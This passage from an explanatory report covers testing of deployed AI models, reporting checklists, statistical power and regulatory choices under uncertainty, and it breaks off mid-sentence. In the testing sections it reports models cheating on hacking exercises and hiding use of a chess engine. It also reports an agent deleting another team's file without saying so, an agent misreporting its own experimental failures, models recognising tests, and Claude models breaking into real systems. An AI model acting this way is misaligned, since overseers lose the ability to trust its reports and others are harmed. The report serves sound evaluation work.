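| 30 of X's 40 reports turn out to be copies of other reports | 1.0 |
| X goes offline for a day and 5,000 people complain | 0.7 |

Publicity has had effects of this size on real drug reports. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. Some of the increase may have come from doctors learning to recognise the condition. People may also be more willing to report dramatic events than mundane ones, according to *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*. Social media users are likely to share a chatbot's praise of a murderer widely within hours, but may never post about a chatbot getting a dose slightly wrong.

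Thirty invented reports would distort the ratio as much as thirty copies of one report, and are harder to find. Anyone can edit a screenshot, or crop out the message in which they told the chatbot to give bad advice. One person can use a language model to word the same false complaint thirty different ways, so a filter for identical text will miss the duplicates.

Researchers have tried using social media to find drug side effects, with mixed results. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared posts on a patient website with official US reports on atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Among reports of pain, 2.5% of those on the website were serious, compared with 38.2% in the official system. WEB-RADR, a large project, advised against relying on social media for broad statistical searches, though *The Value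 of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* criticises the project's software as very basic because it mostly matched strings of text. Today's language models could find many more relevant posts, but they could not supply the missing number of users.

### Making reports usable

A post that says only that Claude has become stupid gives an engineer nothing to look for. A structured form could ask for:

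- the product, the model version and the route of access
- the date and time
- the whole conversation, with any custom instructions, saved memories and settings
- how many times the user tried, and how many of those attempts failed
- any harm that followed
- links to other posts about the same incident.

Such details would have helped Anthropic tell its three faults apart in August 2025. The stray characters, for instance, began on 25 August and never appeared when people used Claude through other companies' platforms. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) shows the value of recording the version. It linked negative reviews of a chatbot app to the version each reviewer was using, and found that ratings rose and fell from release to release.

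A saved transcript is better than a screenshot because readers can see what led up to the answer. Users should remove personal details before posting it. A security tester who has found a way past a model's safeguards should send the transcript to the developer privately and publish it only after the fix, or attackers will use the method too.

Other people can then try to reproduce the problem, though failing to do so may be only weak evidence against it. When Claude's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, assuming the errors occurred at random, someone who sent 100 requests would have had about a 45% chance of missing it. The form should therefore ask how often the problem occurred.

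Incident databases collect reports and preserve them after the original posts disappear. The public AI Incident Database, for example, groups press articles about the same event under one incident number, which removes many duplicates. Researchers still cannot use it to calculate how often incidents occur, and a database that depends on press coverage will mostly contain incidents that journalists find newsworthy.

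Individuals often can't get the evidence they need to prove that a product harmed them. Ian Russell spent years trying to learn what part technology platforms had played in the death of his 14-year-old daughter, Molly, while companies delayed handing over data. In *Bad If True*, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports takes up a proposal from Matias and Orben's *Science* paper for a public registry of severe harms that people have reported but nobody has confirmed. Scientists could use the registry to choose what to study and to justify funding requests, and companies could start designing remedies early. Entries would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. Consumer Reports would collect complaints from the public and involve the people who made them in the research.

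Such a list would suit products that behave differently for each user, because surveys and laboratory tests can easily miss a harm that affects a small group. But ranking allegations by how bad they would be if true could put a convincing fabrication of severe harm at the top. The publicity from being listed would also attract more reports. The registry should therefore score severity and strength of evidence separately, and count only independent cases.

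### Forums as reviewers

On a forum, anyone who knows the subject can respond to a study, not just the few reviewers a journal picks. Soon after the Active Site trial of novices in a biology laboratory appeared in February 2026, a post on a forum popular with people who work on AI risk argued that it had tested the wrong people. According to the post, a dangerous model would help experts first because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so people with some training would have had that help long before a beginner succeeded. The post also noted that earlier attackers were often trained scientists, including members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

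Experts differ so much in skill that two groups are hard to compare. The author therefore suggested giving each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and having half of them start with AI. Comparing each expert with themselves would probably require fewer people. However, experts who started with AI might apply what they had learned from it to the second task, which would make AI look less helpful than it is.

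The author also objected that participants could read online forums but could not post questions or send emails, which a real attacker would do. The author proposed giving both groups every realistic tool but giving AI to only one. That would be more realistic, although someone in the group without AI might then get AI-written answers from strangers.

One reader replied that if one American in a million wants to commit mass murder, a population of 300 million contains 300 such people, while the country's roughly 200,000 biology PhDs include only 0.2. On those numbers, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a beginner for the two groups to pose the same risk. The author answered that experts are still the better early warning, in an exchange that might have taken months in a journal. Both may be right, since beginners could account for most of the eventual danger even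 if experts reveal it sooner.

Forums are less reliable for summarising a whole field. Another contributor to the same forum surveyed the research on AI and biology in 2026 and found 20 papers, including 11 uplift trials. None of the trials tested experienced biologists in a real laboratory. That finding is useful to funders, but the contributor searched without a fixed method, partly by asking AI models for papers, so readers can't tell what the survey missed.

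The survey also contains mistakes that a careful reviewer should have caught. It reports that no group in the Active Site trial completed all the core tasks, when in fact nine participants did. It concludes that any help beginners get from AI in the laboratory is too small to be dangerous, although by its own account both trials behind this conclusion, one with only ten participants, were too small to give a clear answer. A government adviser could use the survey to find the trials, but should take the results from the trials themselves.

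### How findings change as they spread

Social media posts often state findings more generally than the papers do. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, compared 800 findings from scientific papers with versions of them in news articles or tweets. The tweet was more general than the paper in 67% of cases, and the news article in 43%. In one example, a result about fathers became a result about parents. Reports of AI findings are most likely to leave out which model the researchers tested, a detail many authors have already omitted from their abstracts.

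These percentages are rough. The people who judged the pairs often disagreed, and the researchers had excluded reports that were almost identical to the original, so the true rate of distortion is probably lower. Both problems apply to tweets and news, so they matter less when comparing the two.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) analysed 182,000 tweets and found that verified users and those with more followers changed research findings more when reporting them, while organisations kept closer to the original. Some of these changes may be harmless, such as added commentary or plainer language.

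Social media carry far more research than the press. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) followed 20.9 million papers from 2012 to 2019 in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*. Twitter users mentioned 27.5% of them and mainstream media 3.3%, and both favoured heavily cited papers. Scientists on Twitter mostly shared work in their own fields, and more than three quarters of it came from other universities. A policymaker who follows a few specialists will therefore probably hear about important papers that newspapers ignore.

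Yang and colleagues measured which papers people share, but not whether people describe them correctly. A link to a real paper is also weak evidence that the person posting it is reliable. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (Alvarez-Zuzek and Traag, 2025) found that of about 1.2 million users who shared scientific publications during the pandemic, 45% also shared material from unreliable sources.

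## Testing models that are already in use

Online complaints can suggest that a chatbot has changed, but confirming it requires comparing test results from before and after the change. The earlier results are hard to get for a deployed model because its developer can replace almost any part of it without changing the product's name.

### What can change behind a product name

| Part | What the developer can change | Example |
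|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Train the model further under the same name | The flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| Routing | Send some requests to a different model | Claude Fable 5 requests that go to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Hidden instructions | Add or remove text that precedes every conversation | The instruction to Claude Code to keep answers short |
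| Reasoning | Raise or lower how much the model thinks by default | The cut in Claude Code's reasoning in March 2026 |
| Safeguards | Add filters, reviews or requests for confirmation | The biology filters around GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Tools | Connect the model to search, files or memory | Web search in a chatbot |

Routing requests to another model is a particular problem for safety tests. Iacono notes that when a request triggers Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic can pass it to Opus 4.8. Safety testers send many such requests. Suppose a tester sends 200 questions about dangerous biology to Fable 5, and the safeguards pass 150 of them to Opus 4.8. The answers show what a user of the product would get, which is what a school or hospital needs to know. But three quarters of the answers come from Opus 4.8, so they reveal little about what Fable 5 could do for someone who got round the safeguards.

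Developers also have to choose between testing the model and testing the product. OpenAI compared how often GPT-6 Astra and rival models caused unintended harm while operating a computer. According to its announcement of Astra, it used the same generic setup for every model, without the automatic review and confirmation rules that protect users of its products Codex and ChatGPT Work. This made the comparison fairer, but the scores do not describe the products people use. OpenAI reports that Astra did even better with the protections on.

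### What a tester must record

Most researchers leave out details that anyone repeating their test would need. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full papers they checked gave the date of testing. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether that mode was on. Only seven of the 40 studies in Iacono's collection identified the exact version of a model.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, based on the choices that affect a result, such as reasoning mode, tools, scaffolding, prompts and the randomness setting. Medical researchers already have reporting checklists for trials and prediction models that involve AI, but none fits the most common type of study, in which a team puts questions to a commercial model. Researchers can use VERSIO-AI alone or add it to another checklist.

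Iacono's Model Facts cover much of the same ground. The table groups his fields and gives a reason for each.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and provider | One product name can cover several models |
| Access route and region | An app and a developer interface may have different safeguards |
| Dates of testing | Products change without notice |
| System prompt | Different instructions can change the result |
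| Randomness setting and reasoning effort | The same model can score very differently |
| Tools, search and handling of long conversations | They can supply answers the model lacks |
| Number of repeats | One answer may be luck |
| Model used for scoring | A new scorer can look like a new model |
| Cost | Others need to know whether they can afford a rerun |

He also wants authors to report refusals, rerouted requests and fallback models whenever they can observe them.

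The two proposals differ mainly in their intended use. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce VERSIO-AI and funders to make grants conditional on it. Iacono's list starts a procedure that continues after the test. Researchers note which newer models have appeared by the time a journal accepts their paper, retest where necessary, and name the date or event that will prompt the next check. Deployed models need these later steps because even a perfect description of a test in May cannot show how the product behaves in November. Nobody has yet shown that following either proposal leads to better decisions.

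Outsiders often cannot complete the list. Iacono used ChatGPT to help with his paper, and his Model Facts for that work record the exact version, routing, default settings and hidden instructions as unobserved or unlogged. Marking a field "unknown" is still useful because readers can then see which explanations for a later change they cannot rule out.

Small shortcomings in the setup can also compound. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine settings that each reduce a model's performance by 5% together leave it at 63% of its full performance (0.95⁹). Real settings interact, so this is only a rough guide.

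Testers should save every prompt in full, because wording alone can change a safety result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% under the ordinary prompt. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when told not to.

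Complete transcripts matter too, because testers can't tell from scores alone whether a model solved an exercise honestly. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, found an even larger effect in a small chess experiment. When the prompt told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured its ability at chess, the model used a chess program in all 20 games without disclosing it. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" to the prompt, the model used the program in none of five games. A tester who clarified the prompt between testing two versions of a model could therefore wrongly conclude that the second version was safer.

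Anyone who compares results with a developer's published scores should keep a dated copy of those scores, because they can change. OpenAI's draft announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which it sent to journalists, listed an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, but the live page later listed 99.99%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI described such adjustments as normal.

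### A test that can be repeated

A small team could monitor a deployed model like this:

1. **Define the failure.** For a medical chatbot, it might be advising someone with signs of a heart attack to wait until morning.
2. **Write the cases.** The team publishes some as examples and keeps the rest private, so that later models are less likely to learn the answers in training. Running a private case still sends it to the developer, so the team adds a few new cases each time and keeps enough old ones for comparison.
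3. **Run a baseline.** The team puts each case to the current version several times and saves the full answers.
4. **Rerun the cases.** It does so after every announced change, after a cluster of similar complaints and on a fixed schedule, because developers do not announce every change.
5. **Run old and new versions side by side.** While both are available, the team tests them on the same day with the same prompts and settings.
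6. **Score the answers together.** The scorers should not know which version wrote which answer.
7. **Look for the cause.** If the results differ, the team changes one thing at a time, such as the access route or the reasoning setting.
8. **Add the new result to the record.** The old result stays public with its date.

The fifth step has to happen before the model is removed. OpenAI gave three months' notice before removing GPT-5 from ChatGPT. A team that didn't test it in that time could no longer ask it new questions there and could only rescore old answers.

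Running every case on every release may cost too much. Iacono suggests choosing a small subset of cases in advance to rerun for claims that are both important and likely to change. The subset should include difficult cases, safety-critical ones and those near the line between passing and failing. Nobody has checked whether such subsets predict the results of full reruns.

Tests also need to be repeated enough times to separate real differences from luck. The makers of Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, run each task in their AI coding benchmark three times. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security report, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in it. That could be a real improvement, but a model that succeeds half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. Ruby on Rails (2026) acknowledges that luck affected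 its results. Fable completed around 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs but did worse in the official run.

### How many cases reveal a change

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of cases before an update and 5% after it. A standard test divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance normally produces:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √[p(1 − p) × 2/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, p is their average and n is the number of cases in each run. With 500 cases per run:

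z = 0.03 ÷ √(0.035 × 0.965 × 2/500) ≈ 2.6

A result above 1.96 is statistically significant. The last column of the table gives the approximate chance that a test of each size would detect the rise.

| Cases per run | Expected failures, before and after | z | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 and 5 | 1.2 | 21% |
| 500 | 10 and 25 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 20 and 50 | 3.7 | 96% |

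With 100 cases, the team would usually miss a change that more than doubled the danger. With 500, it would usually detect the change, but would still miss it by chance about a quarter of the time. The cases also need to differ. Asking 100 questions five times each is less informative than asking 500 different questions, because a model's answers to the same question tend to be alike.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A team that compares the product with its baseline every week at the 5% significance level can expect two or three significant results a year even if nothing changes, since 52 × 0.05 = 2.6. The team should repeat the test before publishing any surprising result.

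### Repeating a test across generations

Repeated tests can reveal a trend that a single test would not show. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested several generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and checked the answers for medical disclaimers, such as a reminder that a chatbot is no substitute for a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

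These falls are far too large to be chance. However, the researchers identified disclaimers by searching for certain phrases, so they could have missed unusually worded warnings. They also could not count a permanent notice that an app displays beneath the chat. Finding out whether people come to more harm without disclaimers would take a study with people.

Souto, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations*, put 1,041 Brazilian exam questions to GPT-4 in September 2023 and to GPT-4o about a year later. GPT-4 answered 846 correctly and GPT-4o 894, and both got the same 92 wrong. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

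| | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 right** | 791 | 55 |
| **GPT-4 wrong** | 103 | 92 |

GPT-4o correctly answered 103 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and missed 55 that GPT-4 got right, a net gain of 48 questions. Using the same questions for both models makes this gain easier to detect. Questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't affect the result, so z = (103 − 55) ÷ √(103 + 55) ≈ 3.8. The formula for two separate sets of questions would have given only 2.8.

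Testers often save money by giving a new model only the questions that the old one failed. If Souto and colleagues had done this with GPT-4's 195 errors, they would have found that GPT-4o answered 103 of them correctly. Adding those to GPT-4's 846 correct answers would have suggested an accuracy of 91.2%, but GPT-4o's real accuracy was 85.9%. The improvement would have appeared to be 9.9 percentage points instead of 4.6, because this method misses the questions that GPT-4 got right and GPT-4o got wrong.

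Souto and colleagues tested three later models only on the 92 questions that both earlier models had failed. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 49 correctly, o3 answered 44 and o4-mini-high answered 33. These results don't show how the later models would have done on the whole exam.

Luck exaggerates the improvement further. A model with an 80% chance of answering any question correctly will fail about 200 of 1,000 questions. If the tester puts those 200 to the same model again, it will get about 160 right. The later models may also have seen the questions in training, since the exams dated from 2022 and 2023 and were publicly available.

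If a developer fixes a list of reported failures and retests only those, passing shows only that the repairs worked. To find out whether the repairs broke something else, the developer must also rerun cases that the old version handled well.

### Voting questions by two routes

Shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

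Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the website.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because a voter who opens the Claude app may get instructions and safeguards that a direct connection to the model lacks. The testers' reply that the two routes gave comparable results answers the objection if they asked the same questions at about the same time, and enough of them. With 100 questions per route, error rates of 33% and 25% would not differ significantly (z ≈ 1.2). Detecting such a gap reliably would take about 500 questions per route. Testers should therefore publish separate results for each route, with the number of questions, instead of describing them as comparable.

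The errors found through the developer interface still matter because other companies build apps on it, and voters who used those apps might have received the same wrong answers.

Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. The testers could check this by rerunning the October questions and adding new ones in case the company had corrected only the answers it heard about.

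### Two fast public tests

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the questions private, runs them on new releases and publishes a report on each model. At launch, the tracker already covered GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan dates to 17 and 18 November, so the results appeared about two weeks after the models did.

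One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

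| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This table is convincing about the gap between the top and bottom models, but the order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat only slightly more often than Sol or almost as often as Neon. The ranking also depends on the type of risk. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

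A low attack success rate on single attempts can also be misleading. Attackers got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse in 2.9% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made 24 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but Gray Swan found that safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

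Because the questions are private, outsiders cannot judge whether each one is fair. Hoang's chess experiment showed that a small ambiguity in the instructions can make an agent look dishonest. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, which creates a possible conflict of interest. It reduces this problem by paying for the public tests itself and having a written conflict-of-interest policy, though results from a rival tester would be more reassuring. Even so, few outsiders test so many models in the same way so soon after release.

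Epoch AI takes a slower approach to each task and grades the results by hand. *How close is AI to taking my job?*, by one of its researchers, introduced the idea by proposing to try AI on real work tasks at regular intervals. Epoch now gives models some of its employees' tasks, such as designing charts and planning research, and judges the results by the standard it sets for staff. A model's score is the percentage of that standard's requirements it meets, and any score below 100% means a person would have to revise the work.

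Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each in the round reported on 26 October in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that need judgement. While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Testers who leave their experiments to AI agents should look for this mistake in particular.

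Epoch published the next round on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and on the date Gray Swan's tracker gives for GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. The two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so someone who relied on the index would have missed a large difference in how well they do practical work.

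Epoch's tasks come from a single small employer, and its graders have to use judgement. The tasks measure ability rather than safety, although a model that could do this research unaided would matter for both.

Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered, which can distort comparisons over time. By October it had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well on the first attempt. If a model scores 100% on one task and 60% on four others, its average is 68%. Dropping the mastered task lowers the average to 60%, even though the model hasn't changed. Epoch could avoid this by also publishing an average for the tasks that two rounds share.

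Neither test measures what people achieve with a model's help. The six-monthly trials that Righetti proposes could check whether scores like these predict it.

### Models that recognise tests

A staged test is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than earlier models did, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

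Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and never in cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of test cases, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2 × 10% = 2%. If its successor differs only in recognising 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%, even though the successor is no safer in use.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using ordinary accounts, copying the untidy way people write and avoiding well-known test scenarios. They can also search the model's visible reasoning for signs of suspicion and report those cases separately. But a model may recognise a test without any sign of it appearing there, so a low failure rate does not prove that the model behaves well outside tests.

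A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it may take less care if it believes nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

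### What developers' records could add

Developers hold records of real use, which are the best check on staged tests. They could publish, for each product and week, how many requests went to each model version, how many the safeguards rerouted or refused, and how many users reported a problem. Outsiders who count complaints don't know the total number of users or requests, and these figures would supply it. With users' consent, developers could also remove personal details from a sample of real conversations and let independent testers use them as test cases. Models would be less likely to recognise these as tests.

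Large records can reveal events far too rare for a test of 500 cases to catch. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million internal transcripts, mostly from tests and training rather than customers' conversations. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

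Searching customers' conversations for harm would need a similar second stage. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains dangerous medical advice, and a filter catches 90% of such conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it would catch 90 real cases and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Someone would have to review the flagged conversations, or a random sample of them, before publishing a rate. Customers would have to accept that reviewers might read what they wrote.

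The developer would still decide what to search for and what to release, so outsiders need a way to check its work. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of tests with internet access, including the one in which the fourth incident occurred. Staff found the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

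## How much evidence a decision should wait for

Even with good tests and full records, some evidence will arrive after a decision is due. A regulator facing the evidence dilemma can treat waiting as one more option, with a cost of its own. It should wait when:

expected improvement in the decision > expected extra harm during the delay

"Expected" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The improvement is large when a study could change the decision and the wrong decision would do serious harm. It is zero if the regulator would do the same thing whatever the study found.

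### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A regulator has received worrying reports about a chatbot that advises patients on their medicines, and puts the chance that it is harmful at 40%. If it is harmful, it injures ten patients a month. If it is safe, it prevents five injuries a month, which a ban would let happen. The developer will replace it in 24 months, and a six-month study would settle the question. The expected numbers of avoidable injuries are:

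- ban it for good now: 0.6 × 5 × 24 = 72
- allow it for good: 0.4 × 10 × 24 = 96
- allow it for now, then follow the study: 0.4 × 10 × 6 = 24

If the regulator had to make a permanent decision today, it should choose the ban, but waiting for the study is much better. Leaving the chatbot in use causes an expected four injuries a month and a ban causes three, so waiting six months adds six injuries. But the study prevents an expected 54 injuries that a needless ban would cause over the remaining 18 months.

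Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the answer:

| Situation | Ban now | Wait for the study | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 72 | 24 | Wait |
| The study takes 20 months | 72 | 80 | Ban |
| The developer will replace the chatbot in 7 months | 21 | 24 | Ban |
| The regulator can lift the ban after the study | 18 | 24 | Ban |

If a ban is permanent, waiting for a study is worthwhile only if the study takes less than three quarters of the product's remaining life. GPT-5 spent about six months in ChatGPT, so on these numbers a study begun on its first day would have had to finish within four and a half months. A slower study could still be useful if its result also applied to GPT-5's successor.

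The last row assumes that researchers can keep testing the chatbot during the ban, for instance with volunteers. If they can't, the ban also prevents them from gathering more evidence.

People who disagree about the danger may still agree on what to do. If a ban would be permanent and a study would take six months, waiting for the study is best unless the chance of harm is above two thirds. That threshold falls to one third if the regulator can lift the ban.

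Real studies can also be wrong. If this one gave the right answer 80% of the time, waiting would lead to about 49 injuries, still fewer than 72. If it were right less than about 62% of the time, it would not be worth waiting six months for.

### What can be undone

Reversibility matters just as much when a developer decides whether to release a model. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of helping people do serious damage, at 100 units of harm a month. Users would gain 10 units a month either way. A study takes six months, and people would go on using the model for three years.

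| How the developer releases the model | Expected harm if it releases now | Benefit lost if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted on its own servers | 0.05 × 100 × 6 = 30 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| As weights that anyone can download | 0.05 × 100 × 36 = 180 | 10 × 6 = 60 |

With the hosted model, the developer can tighten the safeguards when a bad result comes in, so the harm lasts six months and an early release is the better choice. But the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so if it plans to publish the weights of the same model, with the same 5% risk, it should wait for the study.

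This makes hosted models look safer than they are, because stopping the cause does not always undo the harm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a language-learning app. If long-time users stop for a week, they keep most of what they learned, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, a teenager who has grown dependent on a chatbot may not recover when the company changes it. Developers should count such harm as permanent even if they can change the product overnight.

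Their paper also gives a reason not to wait for a randomized trial that measures people one at a time when the worry is about society as a whole. In a Facebook experiment, a message that let people share that they had voted produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. A trial that compared only individuals with and without the message would have missed most of the effect.

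### The debate over evidence-based policy

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) proposes requiring less evidence before testing remedies, an approach it calls "minimum viable evidence". Researchers now often have to show that a technology causes harm before they test remedies. Under the proposal, as the University of Cambridge describes it, they would do both at the same time. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would decide how much evidence is needed to start. Less would be needed if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret.

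The threshold governs only when a test of a remedy may begin, and nobody has to adopt the remedy afterwards. It can therefore reasonably depend on a company's secrecy, even if secrecy does not make a product more dangerous. Without such a rule, a company can also protect itself by withholding data. However, a company that blocks research can block the test of a remedy too. Researchers would then have to try remedies that don't need its help, such as a browser extension or a school policy.

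*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a lack of evidence can itself be a reason to regulate. The paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Poor evidence may justify postponing a ban, but it strengthens the case for a process rule that would produce better evidence.

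Casper and colleagues base their argument on how lopsided the existing evidence is. Companies disclose selectively. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have not happened yet, just as the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. They also quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The tobacco case shows that an industry can abuse the demand for evidence, though a falsely accused industry would make the same demand.

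They list 15 process goals, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the UK and the US had each fully adopted one.

Critics can say that such rules produce paperwork instead of evidence, since developers write most of the documents themselves. Casper and colleagues accept that the rules are a burden, but point out that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. Their answer to the problem of empty documents is that independent assessors would check the developers' work, and a court could compare one company's precautions with its competitors'. At present, lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down in case the documents turn up in a lawsuit. A duty to document would prevent companies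 from following that advice, although a company could still avoid looking for dangers it would have to record.

Casper and colleagues direct part of their criticism at a 2024 essay in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. That position is close to the rule for waiting above, and the two groups disagree less than the criticism suggests. Members of Bommasani's group have since argued that governments should speed up the production of evidence by encouraging testing before release, requiring companies to publish more about their safety work, and monitoring harms afterwards. They would also give legal protection to outside researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test whether its safeguards work.

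A government could follow all of this advice and still never act, because there is always another study to wait for. The group proposes an if-then rule, which fixes the response before the evidence exists. For example, a developer might agree to switch on stricter filters within a week if a trial finds that AI doubles novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task. People who disagree about whether a trial will find this can still agree on what to do if it does. The trigger has to be as precise as a preregistered analysis, or the argument will start again when the result arrives.

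Even after evidence arrives, the bodies reviewing it may rely on largely different studies. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared reports by three US bodies on social media and young people's mental health. The reports cited similar kinds of studies, but only four of 617 journal articles appeared in all three. Of the 355 articles mainly about the effects of social media, 16.6% used methods that could plausibly show cause and effect.

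The US Surgeon General's office concluded that there was not enough evidence to call social media safe for children, and urged limits on access. The National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, and advised caution about such limits. Both conclusions can be true. Better studies alone might not have led the two bodies to agree, because the Surgeon General's office put the burden of proof on those who consider social media safe, while the National Academies put it on those who want to restrict it.

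Worse, some of the differences arose because reports cited sources that did not support their claims. The American Psychological Association stated that endless scrolling is especially risky for young people, and cited a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski want reports to match each claim to its source, state the limits of the evidence and include contrary findings.

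A company could use such candour about uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The researchers reply that governments always decide with incomplete information, and that an honest account of the uncertainty helps them choose. However, they did not examine whether the recommended policies would work, so their study cannot show which body gave the best advice. The same disputes may well recur over AI. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, want researchers to correct this field's known weaknesses before a wave of studies on AI and children begins.

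### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began to let an AI system prescribe acne treatment, under rules that loosen as evidence comes in. Nolla Health, the company behind the system, calls this the first US pilot in which a state regulator lets AI issue initial prescriptions. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

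ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

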